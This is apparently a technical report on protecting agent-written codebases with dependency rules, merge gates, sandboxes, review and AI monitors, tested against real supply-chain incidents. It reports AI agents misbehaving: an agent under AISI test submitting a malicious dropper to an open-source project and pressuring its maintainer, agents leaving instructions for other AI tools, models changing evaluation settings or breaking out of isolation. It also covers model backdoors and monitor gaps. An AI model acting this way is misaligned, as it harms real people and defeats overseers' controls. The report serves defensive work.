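| TACIT | Code the agent runs stays within its permissions and can't reveal sealed data, except through excluded channels | Compiler, capability library, runtime, local language model |
| Capslock with capcheck | No package has gained a capability that the analysis can detect | Analyser, list of privileged functions, settings, lock file |
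| GoLeash | No monitored operation goes ahead outside the approved packages and call chains, when set to block | Linux kernel, Go runtime, GoLeash, function names in the program, policy |
| NodeShield | No package imports code or uses a covered capability outside its lists | Node.js, package manager and registry, inventory generator, NodeShield, both lists |

Only TACIT aims to prove something about where secret data can go. GoLeash and NodeShield can stop a package from opening a connection it has no permission to open, but neither checks what an approved package sends.

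Run-time enforcers have the advantage of needing to understand little about the code. GoLeash doesn't have to work out what confusing code might do, because the kernel reports what it is doing. But the team has to run GoLeash wherever the program runs and prevent the agent from tampering with it. Cesarano and colleagues note that tampering would take administrator-level privileges, so an agent with those privileges on the production servers could undermine it. With capcheck, the team needs to protect only the build system and the lock file, but a call that Capslock misses goes into the product, and nothing later stops it.

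The policy is the component a coding agent is most likely to affect through its ordinary work. GoLeash learns from a program the team already trusts, and capcheck accepts whatever is in the code when somebody creates the lock file. If the agent wrote that first version, its unwanted behaviour could become part of the baseline. A team could avoid this by writing the permissions before the agent starts, as it would with an architecture rule. In the billing program, the team would decide that Reports gets no network access, even if the first version of the code appears to need it.

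## Reports from codebases where agents work under these checks

In February 2026, OpenAI published an account of a product for which its coding agent, Codex, had written all the code, including the architecture checks and build settings. A few other organisations have described how they use similar checks. Most of these reports are by people describing their own projects, and none has a control group, so they are better evidence of how teams organise the checks than of how well the checks work.

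### OpenAI's layered codebase

According to Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), the project began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Three engineers, later seven, described tasks to Codex and wrote no code themselves. Böckeler calls this ban on handwritten code a forcing function because it obliged the team to build whatever tools and rules the agent needed. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about ten a day, with an average net gain of some 670 lines each. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

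The team divided the program into business domains, such as app settings, and gave every domain the same layers in the same order:

Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI

Dependencies may run in only one direction along this sequence. Presumably later layers can use earlier ones, so the user interface (UI) can use a data type but not the reverse. Six layers have 30 possible dependencies from one layer to another (6 × 5), and the one-way rule permits at most 15 of them.

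Every domain gets shared functions, such as login, connectors and telemetry (data about how the program is running), through one interface called Providers, and the rules forbid any other route. If the connectors reach outside services, Providers resembles Gateway in the billing program, and the checks would likewise miss data sent by a permitted route.

Structural tests and custom linters enforce the design. The linters scan source code for forbidden patterns and also check things such as file size, naming and the format of log messages. Each error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the problem. When written guidance fails to prevent a mistake, the engineers have Codex turn the guidance into a rule.

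The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, but the file crowded out the task and soon went out of date. Codex now starts with about 100 lines that point to more detailed documents. Automated checks look for broken links and outdated material in those documents, and another agent regularly proposes corrections.

Lopopolo credits the strict structure with letting the agents work quickly without architectural drift. That may be right, but the account doesn't include how many violations the linters caught or missed, so a reader can't separate the linters' effect from that of the tests, the documents or the model.

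Lopopolo reports that Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop." Background agents now search for poor patterns and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, and warns against expecting the same results in a repository without similar investment.

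### What the agents controlled

A team that distrusted its agent would have to worry about how much of this process the agent controlled. Codex wrote the linters, tests, build configuration, release tools and repository management scripts. It reviewed its own changes, asked other agents to review them, and kept revising until those agents approved the changes. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents often merged their own work.

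The repository also had "minimal blocking merge gates," though Lopopolo doesn't specify which checks could stop a merge. When a test failed intermittently, the team often ran it again later and let other work continue. The team reasoned that because agents produce changes much faster than people can review them, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible if there were fewer changes to handle.

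That argument works for an untidy import, which an agent can remove next week, but works badly for exfiltration, because nobody can get customer records back once they have left the company. Sabotage may also do damage before anyone corrects it.

Codex could therefore modify most of what a security engineer would count as the trusted base, and the account mentions no separate approval for changes to the linters. OpenAI may have had unpublished controls. Lopopolo presents the arrangement as a way to keep a codebase coherent while building it quickly, never as a defence against a hostile agent.

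The team also had Codex rewrite parts of some public libraries, including a small helper that limits how many tasks run at once, because the agent could more easily inspect and change code inside the repository. This removes an outside package that an attacker might compromise, but it adds agent-written code that someone would have to check if they didn't trust the agent.

### Red Hat and Netflix

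*Engineering an AI-ready code base* (Red Hat, 2026), by Riccardo Forina, describes a smaller case. Forina's team was rewriting the interface administrators use to manage roles and permissions for Red Hat's cloud console. The old and new versions shared a repository, and many of the rules that kept them separate existed only in chat messages and review comments. One such rule allowed only files in the data layer to import the packages that communicate with the server.

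The team spent a day writing the rules into an AGENTS.md file of about 200 lines and turned the most important ones into four lint rules. One of these requires certain directories to use the new permission system and lets others keep the old one. The exception is part of the rule, so nobody has to remember it. The rule matters for security because a wrong permission check may give a user access they should not have. It can detect which system the code uses, but presumably not whether the code checks for the right permission.

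Before the rules were written down, the coding assistant imported code across the boundary and used the wrong permission checks, and every change needed correction. Red Hat reports that afterwards the assistant's code was usually right the first time, and the lint rules caught the remaining mistakes. The article gives no error rates, but it reports that commits rose from about 12 a month to 53 in January 2026, the first full month with the rules in place. Commits are a crude measure of work (one touched 840 files), and a single busy month may have had other causes.

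Forina used the agent very differently from OpenAI's team. Forina reviewed everything, reading the agent's reasoning as it worked and giving riskier changes more attention. AI helped write the lint rules, documents and tests here too, but people made the architectural decisions.

Programmers normally keep ArchUnit rules in the test suite of a single repository. Netflix's *Nebula ArchRules* lets an organisation package them as libraries that any number of repositories can use. Netflix runs 358 rules across more than 5,000 repositories, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Scaling ArchUnit with Nebula ArchRules* (2026), a summary that quotes the company's engineering blog. The rules have detected nearly a million issues, about 1,000 of them violations of high-priority rules.

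In *Scaling ArchUnit with Nebula ArchRules*, a talk abstract, Burns lists the project's uses as measuring technical debt and enforcing security fixes and common standards. The project is not specifically about AI agents. According to sysdesign-wiki, high-priority violations can fail a build, while the others go into reports. The rules run whenever a repository builds its main branch, normally after a merge, so much of the system measures violations already in the code. The results go to a central portal, where engineers outside a repository can see whether its violations increase.

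### How a team records an exception

A company with a million known issues cannot block every change until someone has fixed them all. Apache Flink, an open-source stream-processing system, handles old violations with ArchUnit's baselines, which the project calls violation stores. A contributor who fixes an old violation commits the updated store with the fix.

Apache's instructions for a new violation are stricter. The contributor should:

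1. Check whether the tool is right and, if it is, try to rework the change.
2. Open an issue in the project's tracker if the rule seems wrong, so that someone can improve it.
3. If the violation has to stay, set `freeze.refreeze=true` in the configuration file, run the tests again and then undo the setting.

The third step writes every current violation of the rule into the store, including any that the contributor had not noticed. In Zhang's notation, this makes the baseline B equal to E ∩ P, so N, the set of new violations, is empty and the rule passes. Each new exception appears as an added line in the store, so a reviewer can still see it if they read the file before the merge.

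Rewording a rule can also affect its baseline, because ArchUnit uses the rule's description to find its store. A new description creates a new store, and somebody has to delete the old one by hand. To avoid this work, Flink's developers give each rule a fixed description, which also preserves the history of exceptions. Someone reviewing a new store would have to judge the whole list again.

The rules also determine which code the check covers. Apache tells Flink's contributors to exclude non-Java code from ArchUnit checks because some Scala constructs cause problems, although sysdesign-wiki lists support for multiple JVM languages as one of ArchUnit's strengths. A team with code in both Java and Scala would need another check for the Scala code.

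### Fixing the code or changing the model

Teams often leave known violations in place. *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation* (Buckley, Ali and colleagues, 2015) followed five systems at four financial firms. An architect or senior developer for each system drew the intended design in a tool that displayed violations immediately. At least four months later, the teams had removed no more than half of the violations in any system and none in two of them, and they had no plans to deal with the rest.

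Only one of the five architects changed any code, redirecting a small group of calls to an existing interface. Three changed the model of the architecture. One of these had found code that bypassed the approved interfaces and raised it with the developers, who "said no way" because using the interfaces would slow the system down, so the architect added the dependency to the model. Another accepted a widespread violation because removing it would take a lot of work and it didn't harm the design's goals.

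These decisions may well have been right. Buckley and colleagues argue that "architecture conformance" is a misleading name because it suggests that the code should always change to fit the model. They prefer to speak of consistency between the two. They also noticed that security never came up in the sessions, even though the systems belonged to financial firms. The participants discussed only performance and modularity, perhaps because other software frameworks handled security.

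Changing the architecture model to allow existing violations can hide later ones. Buckley and colleagues describe an earlier study at IBM in which the model was altered to cover an old component and several trivial violations, and the hidden violations then grew. A baseline is safer because it exempts only the calls recorded in it. If the billing team records one existing call from Reports to Gateway, a different call will still fail, whereas adding the Reports-to-Gateway pair to the permitted list would let every future call between the two modules pass.

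Teams do better when they begin early and block the merge, at least in one small project. Pinto, Terra and colleagues, in *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration*, a paper from 2017, followed a Java system for operating remote cameras through six releases. Their tool, ArchCI, tests each change on a temporary branch and merges it only if it finds no violations. The developers added rules gradually as they moved features from an older codebase:

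| Release (2015) | Rules in force | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 8 | 9 |
| 26 August | 15 | 5 |
| 9 September | 19 | 6 |
| 21 September | 23 | 13 |
| 7 October | 28 | 9 |
| 28 October | 42 | 0 |

The team fixed all 42 violations, each before the next release. Some kinds of violation came back because developers copied old code that already broke the rules. In three releases, for example, service code used a database library reserved for another module.

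The camera system had fewer than 14,000 lines, and one of its three developers wrote the rules and corrected the violations. The financial systems were already in use, and three of them were extremely large. The difference in results could therefore come from the gate, the early start, the system's size or that developer's enthusiasm. Pinto and colleagues mention a human-resources system with more than 2,200 violations, most of them unfixed.

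Rules can be wrong as well. The developer of the camera system wrote one that allowed service code to depend only on controller code, which unintentionally forbade using Java's standard library. It produced a large number of violations, and he removed it. After the last release, he and the researchers reduced the 44 rules written during the project to 14. They merged some, dropped irrelevant ones and widened others from declarations alone to every kind of dependency, as they should have been written.

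The projects that Ghimire and Damian studied, in which most of the rules were instructions to agents, look more like the financial firms. When developers wrote a rule that the code already broke, the code nearly always still broke it at the end of the observation period, which typically lasted about two months. Some teams were making progress. One project had told agents to avoid a user-interface library that it was removing, and it cut its imports of that library from 132 to 74. Agents seem to have made few of these repairs, though the numbers are small. Only 2 of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports showed traces of an agent, while about 7 would have been expected if agents had made such repairs as often as people did.

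### Who may change the rules and the gate

Good teams often change their rules, so a proposal to change one is weak evidence of bad intent, and a team can't sensibly ban such proposals. It has to decide who may approve changes to the rules, the map from files to modules, the baseline and the merge gate, and whether the person or agent who wrote the code may also approve them.

ArchCI keeps its rules in a file in the repository. When a pull request edits that file, the tool checks the whole project against the edited rules. Pinto and colleagues chose this so that a stricter rule would immediately reveal old violations, which is useful among trusted colleagues. But an untrusted agent could edit the rules that its own pull request is checked against. The same file can also mark a rule as technical debt, so that violations produce a warning instead of blocking the merge.

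A safer gate would check each change against the rules already on the main branch and accept new rules only in a separate pull request that a person approves. This would help enforce Zhang's assumption that the agent has no authority over the check. The assumption needs enforcing, since OpenAI reported that some of its agents changed the settings of an evaluation in July 2026.

Agents already help write the rules in many projects. About a quarter of the instruction files that Ghimire and Damian examined were added in commits with visible traces of an agent. In three projects, agent-assisted commits added both a rule and some of the code that broke it. An instruction file is only guidance, but who can edit it matters much more when a tool such as ContextCov turns it into checks.

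The common hosting services can separate these rights. GitHub lets a team name owners for particular files and require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to them. A team could name people as owners of the rules, the map, the baseline, the build configuration and the list of owners itself. It would also have to specify which application's check results GitHub should accept, and remove the administrators' exemption, which could let an agent with an administrator's credentials merge despite a failed check.

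Shared rule libraries like Netflix's can be kept in a separate repository, where an agent that can write only to the billing program cannot edit them. The billing program's build still has to apply the rules, however, and sysdesign-wiki describes the threshold for failing a build as configurable. If that threshold is set in the project's build file, the file needs an owner too. In Flink, objections to a rule go to an issue tracker, so the people responsible for it can consider the argument before they change it.

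Reviewing exceptions to the rules could take people little time. OpenAI's team merged about ten changes a day, or 300 a month. If 0.29% of them broke a dependency rule, the rate Ghimire and Damian found for agent-assisted commits, a person would have to consider about one exception a month. At the 20% rate Canedo measured when Claude Sonnet 4.6 built whole programs, there would be 60 exceptions a month. OpenAI's merges were large, so the lower estimate may be too low, and neither estimate includes proposals to change the rules themselves. Even 60 decisions a month would take far less time than reviewing all 300 changes, but the reviewer would see only the changes the check flagged.

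## What real incidents show about where malicious code enters

In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project through a pull request. Merge gates are built to check pull requests, but in several other well-known attacks, the malicious code entered at a point that no merge gate examines.

Attackers can target five main places: the project's source code, an outside package it uses, the build that turns the source into a finished program, the release that publishes the program, and the tools on a developer's machine. A source-level dependency rule, such as the one that lets only Gateway import the network library, covers only the project's own source. Nobody seems to have tested such rules on the attacks described here, so any statement about what a rule would have caught is an inference.

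### A malicious pull request from an agent under test

AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their skill at cyberattacks in simulated networks called cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI compared a new range with an existing one in July, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

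AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools, and switching off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour. The public can't get the models in this configuration. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. None tried to break out, but they had no need to, because the internet connection was part of the test.

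Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained such an action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

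In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to the open-source project and pressed its maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a target inside the range. AISI had also given some agents the wrong prompt, which led them to believe the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. This can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents with the right instructions also took unsanctioned actions. AISI has not established when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world.

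The incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual reasons for distrusting an agent. Nobody had injected instructions, and nobody is known to have poisoned the model. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. It was mistaken about its target, but it wrote the malicious code on purpose. A team that worries only about agents with hostile goals of their own could miss the simpler danger of an agent with a hard task, broad access and no clear limits.

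A student at the University of Texas at Dallas stopped the attack by warning the maintainer about the code, and the maintainer closed the pull request. SC Media reports that the student had begun to doubt his conclusion during the online discussion, but confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help analyse it. AISI separately noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

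AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier." Its alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live.

A dependency rule might have blocked the pull request. Its code was a dropper, a program that installs other malicious software. Installing software usually means writing a file and starting a program, and both need privileged libraries. If the project had let only a few modules use those libraries, a check would probably have flagged the dropper in any other module, but not in those few.

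An automated check would also have had one advantage over the student, because no argument in the discussion could have changed its result. However, someone can still persuade a maintainer to grant an exception.

A gate on the project would not have stopped most of the other actions. The agent also sent messages directly to people and left instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find. Neither action changed source code, so an architecture check would have had nothing to examine. The same is true of what happened to AISI's own systems, because the agents acted by running commands and using the internet. OpenAI agents also acted outside the normal path for submitting code when they changed the settings of an evaluation in July 2026.

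### SolarWinds and the build system

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors corporate networks. By the company's timeline, attackers were inside its systems in September 2019 and injected test code into Orion builds that autumn. In February 2020 they added a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), which SolarWinds shipped in updates released between March and June. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The White House later said the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

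SolarWinds told investors that the malicious code was never in its source repository. It entered during the build, after programmers review and merge source code. A dependency check on the repository would have examined clean code and correctly reported no violation.

Running a second check on the finished program might have helped. Let S be the set of dependencies that a tool extracts from the reviewed source and S′ the set that it extracts from the released program. Any member of

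S′ \ S

is a dependency that the build added, and someone should be able to explain it. This comparison would have several weaknesses. Compilers add harmless dependencies of their own, so a team would need a list of expected differences. Malicious code that uses only existing dependencies would leave the difference empty, which is a particular concern for a product like Orion that already uses the network heavily. And if the comparison ran on the compromised build system, the attackers might be able to change the result.

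FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the compromise in December 2020, about nine months after the first affected release. It was investigating a theft from its own network and traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds update.

### XZ Utils and the release archive

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In February and March 2024, its maintainers released two versions that contained a backdoor. The person responsible had contributed to the project for about two years and had become one of its maintainers. On some systems, the backdoor could have let an attacker take control through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

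Some of the attack's malicious material was in the public repository as test data, but a build instruction needed to activate it was only in the release archives that the maintainers published for download. An architecture check normally maps and examines source files, so it would probably have ignored the test data. It also could not have found the build instruction by checking the repository, because the instruction wasn't there.

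The attacker was also a maintainer. Maintainers can often approve changes, make releases and edit the rules, so a gate inside the project would have depended partly on the person it was meant to restrict. Rules about who may change the gate would have mattered more than the dependency rules.

A dependency rule might have been more useful in a different place. OpenSSH, the program that handles the remote logins, did not use the XZ library directly. Several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a computer's background services, and a systemd library used the XZ library. The dependencies formed a chain:

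OpenSSH → systemd library → XZ library

Suppose a distribution had a rule that its login program could load only libraries on a short approved list, whether directly or through other libraries. A check of this rule would have reported the XZ library long before it contained anything malicious. The maintainers might have approved it anyway, since it was a respected package. But they would have had to decide whether such a powerful program needed a compression library, and removing the library would have blocked this route to OpenSSH.

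A rule used this way reduces the number of packages that can do serious damage if someone compromises them, and the tool doesn't have to recognise malicious code. But the rule has to cover indirect dependencies, and somebody has to apply it to the assembled system, because checking either project's source alone wouldn't reveal the whole chain.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why SSH logins on a test system were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He reported it publicly on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. By then it had reached test and development versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in ordinary use.

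### An impostor database package

Cesarano and colleagues describe an attacker who published a package with a name similar to that of BoltDB, a database library for the Go language. The package worked as a normal database but also connected to the attacker's server and ran whatever commands it received. Go's module mirror, a public service that stores copies of packages, kept supplying the malicious version long after the public repository appeared clean. The security company Socket reported the package in February 2025, more than three years after it was published.

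The malicious code was inside an outside package, but a project could use it only by naming that package in its own source or configuration, which a source-level check can detect. In the billing program, for instance, the team might allow Storage to import only one particular database package. If an agent imported the impostor instead, the name would not match exactly and the gate would reject the change.

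Whether this would work depends on how the team writes the rule. A rule that forbids Reports from importing the real database would not block an unfamiliar package. A list of permitted packages is safer because it rejects everything else by default, although a person must still check each proposed addition closely. If the list's author had copied the wrong name, the rule would have permitted the impostor and rejected the real library.

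Once a project had accepted the package, an ordinary architecture rule would have little further effect. The storage code would be using its approved database, and the connection to the attacker's server would start inside code that the project's own rules don't cover. A package permission tool would be more likely to catch the attack, because a local database library rarely needs to open outgoing connections or run commands. But the tool would miss both behaviors if the team had created its baseline by running the impostor.

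Attackers can also compromise a package that a team has good reason to trust. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of Microsoft's `agent-framework` on PyPI, Python's main public package registry, contained code for stealing credentials. A list of permitted package names would not distinguish these releases from earlier ones. The team would need to specify exact versions and examine each new version before accepting it.

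The malicious code ran as soon as Python started, without the project's own code having to import the package. Restricting which module may import `agent-framework` would therefore probably have made no difference on a machine with an affected release installed. The stolen credentials included those for GitHub Actions, which many teams use to run their automated checks. If they had enough permissions, the attacker might have been able to change the checks themselves.

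### An altered extension for a coding agent

On 29 October 2026, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, received a malicious copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which provided Cursor with AI training and computing services.

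The attacker used the key to copy records of coding agents' sessions from a shared storage area. A few of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed. These let the attacker into some of Cursor's internal tools, which held more credentials, including one for the cache that supplied extensions to users. The attacker then replaced copies of the Claude Code extension there.

The underlying registry, Open VSX, never contained the malicious version. Microsoft also said that its own extension marketplace and Anthropic's package on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, were unaffected (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). A check on Anthropic's source would have found nothing because the attacker changed only the copies that Cursor distributed.

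A check on the users' projects would have found nothing either, because extensions are tools on a developer's machine and are usually not part of the source code that developers submit. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) points out that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a malicious one can immediately read local files and source code. In the billing company, it could read the code for all five modules even if none of them depended on it.

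The compromise could still affect source code later, because someone who controls a developer's machine might submit harmful changes from that developer's account. The merge gate would examine those changes as usual. It is safer to run the required checks on a separate machine, since the attacker may control the developer's computer and any check that runs only there.

The malicious code tried to set up a lasting remote login. Cursor's *Security notice* says that errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights would have prevented the login on most computers, but the code still sent information about each machine to the attacker. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed them.

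Hall's company, Phorion, which makes software for detecting attacks on Macs, says it discovered the altered extension. In a report published the next day, Phorion described a compromise of the official extension and named one affected version. Two weeks later, Cursor said the change had happened in its own cache and named a second affected version. Early reports of an attack are often wrong about where it began, so it makes sense to wait for a fuller investigation before deciding which safeguard failed.

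The attack did not affect Cursor's own editor. The company releases it from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never reached, and the attacker didn't obtain the keys Cursor uses to sign releases. An attacker with access to the editor's releases could have affected far more people than the 5,000 who requested one extension.

### Agents that are hostile before they start work

Someone can also tamper with the agent itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code or do other harm. The paper covers post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a general model for particular uses. A company that gets a dataset or checkpoint from an outside supplier may introduce hostile behaviour into its agent without changing any of its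 product's source code.

Some developers train cheaper agents on records of other agents' work, which gives attackers another possible way in. The session records that the attacker copied from Cursor were available for model training. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not use it to alter them. With write access, it might have let an attacker poison future models as well as steal data.

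A different group at Microsoft showed that an attacker may not need to train the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the researchers directly changed fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. The altered model behaved normally until a chosen trigger appeared, then gave an attacker's command. Microsoft had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack.

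Ordinary testing is weak evidence against such a trigger. If each test has an independent chance p of containing it, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in k tests is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If a trigger appears in one test in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 tests all come back clean is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A trigger that depends on a future date is even harder to catch, because tests that use today's date would never contain it. An agent's good record is therefore a poor reason to relax the checks on its work.

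A merge gate has the advantage of treating every change the same way, however well the agent has behaved before. But in Microsoft's example, the agent downloaded and ran an attacker's code during a routine task, and a merge gate would not detect that.

Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious changes to a model when they examined its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. Reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. A team that uses a model only through an outside company's service would normally have to rely on that company to make the comparison. An architecture check can't replace this comparison, because the product's source code doesn't show whether someone has altered the model.

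### Which attacks become public

These incidents are a selected sample, because an attack becomes a well-known case only if somebody discovers it, understands it and publishes it. When a dependency check rejects a malicious pull request, the team may see only a failed test, close the request and never learn that the author meant harm. The public record therefore probably omits attacks that checks stopped, along with attacks that nobody has discovered.

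This selection can change which route looks most common. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts through source changes and 20 through build systems. If 0.5% of the first group and 25% of the second become public, there will be five public cases of each. The routes would look equally common, although attackers used source changes 50 times as often. The real numbers are unknown.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for dependency checks from these incidents. No dependency check discovered any of the attacks, but most of the malicious code was outside what such a check covers, and there is no public evidence that the affected projects had suitable rules. The incidents are more useful for finding places a team has left unchecked. A team with strict rules on its source code still needs a way to examine its packages, builds, releases and tools.

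The discoveries also depended heavily on circumstances. The XZ backdoor slowed a login enough for an engineer to investigate, and FireEye was examining a breach of its own network. A more careful attacker might have avoided detection in both cases. The table leaves out attacks that remain hidden, so its times to discovery may not be representative.

| Incident | Where the malicious part entered | Would a source-level dependency rule examine that place? (inference) | What led to its discovery | Approximate time to discovery |
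|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI agent's pull request, 2026 | Proposed source change | Yes, but it would catch the code only if the code broke a rule | A student's inspection; AISI's monitoring separately found the agent's activity | Up to 3 days |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Build system | No | A customer's investigation of its own breach | 9 months from the first affected release |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Release archive and test data | Mostly no, though a rule on the assembled system could flag the library | An engineer's investigation of slow logins | 5 weeks |
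| BoltDB impostor, reported 2025 | Outside package | Only the import of the package | A security company's research | More than 3 years |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, 2026 | Developer tool, through the marketplace's cache | No | A security company's detection, by its own account | Less than 12 hours |

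## How the checks compare with isolation, review and monitoring

A dependency check examines submitted source code, so it does not affect what an agent does while it works or what happens to the code after a merge. Teams use other safeguards for those stages. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Isolation mainly limits the damage. Review and monitoring help people notice failures, and supply-chain measures help them confirm that the released program is the one they reviewed.

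### Sandboxes and network restrictions

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. These limits apply regardless of what the source code looks like. For example, the operating system blocks an agent from changing files outside its workspace. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write within its workspace and denies network access by default, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site.

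A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files, while one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The billing company could similarly set a firewall so that the finished program can contact only its payment provider. The dependency rule would then control which module sends data, and the firewall would control where the data go. A firewall is a poor substitute for the rule if all five modules run as one process, because it can't distinguish a connection opened by Gateway from one opened by Reports. GoLeash can, because it reads the chain of calls.

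A sandbox or firewall would not catch the wrong totals in Invoicing, because an agent assigned to edit Invoicing has permission to write that file and the faulty version performs no unusual operations when it runs. These restrictions also don't show whether data sent to an approved address should have gone there.

A team that relies on isolation has to trust both the software and its settings, and failures of each came to light in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in a third-party environment, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. Testing the settings before each run should catch most mistakes in them, but it is much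 less likely to reveal an unknown flaw.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Fixing weak isolation can be even more disruptive. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after one of its agents submitted malicious code to a real project. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, about two months later.

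### Human review

A reviewer can ask what a change is for. One who knows the tax rules may notice that Invoicing now computes the wrong totals, even though every dependency is allowed. Review normally happens before the merge, so a reviewer can keep harmful code out of the product.

Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. Those codebases contain most of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code.

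The main drawback of review is the attention it requires. In a statement quoted by Tessl, Anthropic said that developers are stretched thin and many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads." At OpenAI's rate of 300 merges a month, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 100 hours a month. The average merge there added about 670 lines, so a reviewer would have to read more than 30 lines a minute to finish in that time.

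Approving an agent's individual actions is even more tedious. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before each command or file change, and they approved roughly 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, although the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. A dependency check could help reviewers in a similar way if it freed them from checking imports so they could concentrate on what the code does.

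People also make mistakes when they review an automated tool's warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and those environments then stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Monitoring by other AI models

An AI monitor is usually a language model that reviews another model's work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that examine an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Unlike a dependency check, a monitor can compare what an agent did with what its user asked for, and it can cover the whole session as well as the submitted code.

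Some monitors act in real time. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors check records afterwards, which is easier to fit around ordinary work but can't prevent irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer records.

The April risk update describes a system of the second kind. One monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it examined. A second stage discarded 95% of the first stage's flags, and researchers read roughly 50 sessions a week. When Anthropic inserted five records from a practice attack into a day's traffic, four of them reached the researchers. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably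 because the second stage prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic also has a Claude model review proposed code changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. In the billing program, such a reviewer might flag a change described as "add currency summaries" that also alters how Invoicing rounds its totals.

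The team has to trust the monitor's judgement and trust that the records it receives are complete. If the monitor relies on the agent's reasoning, that reasoning also has to reflect what the agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

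Monitoring requires paying for a second model to read much of what the first one does and paying people to investigate its warnings. Investigators can also use the monitoring records after an incident. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigating incidents as part of oversight, alongside testing models before release and monitoring them in use.

### Provenance, two-person approval and reproducible builds

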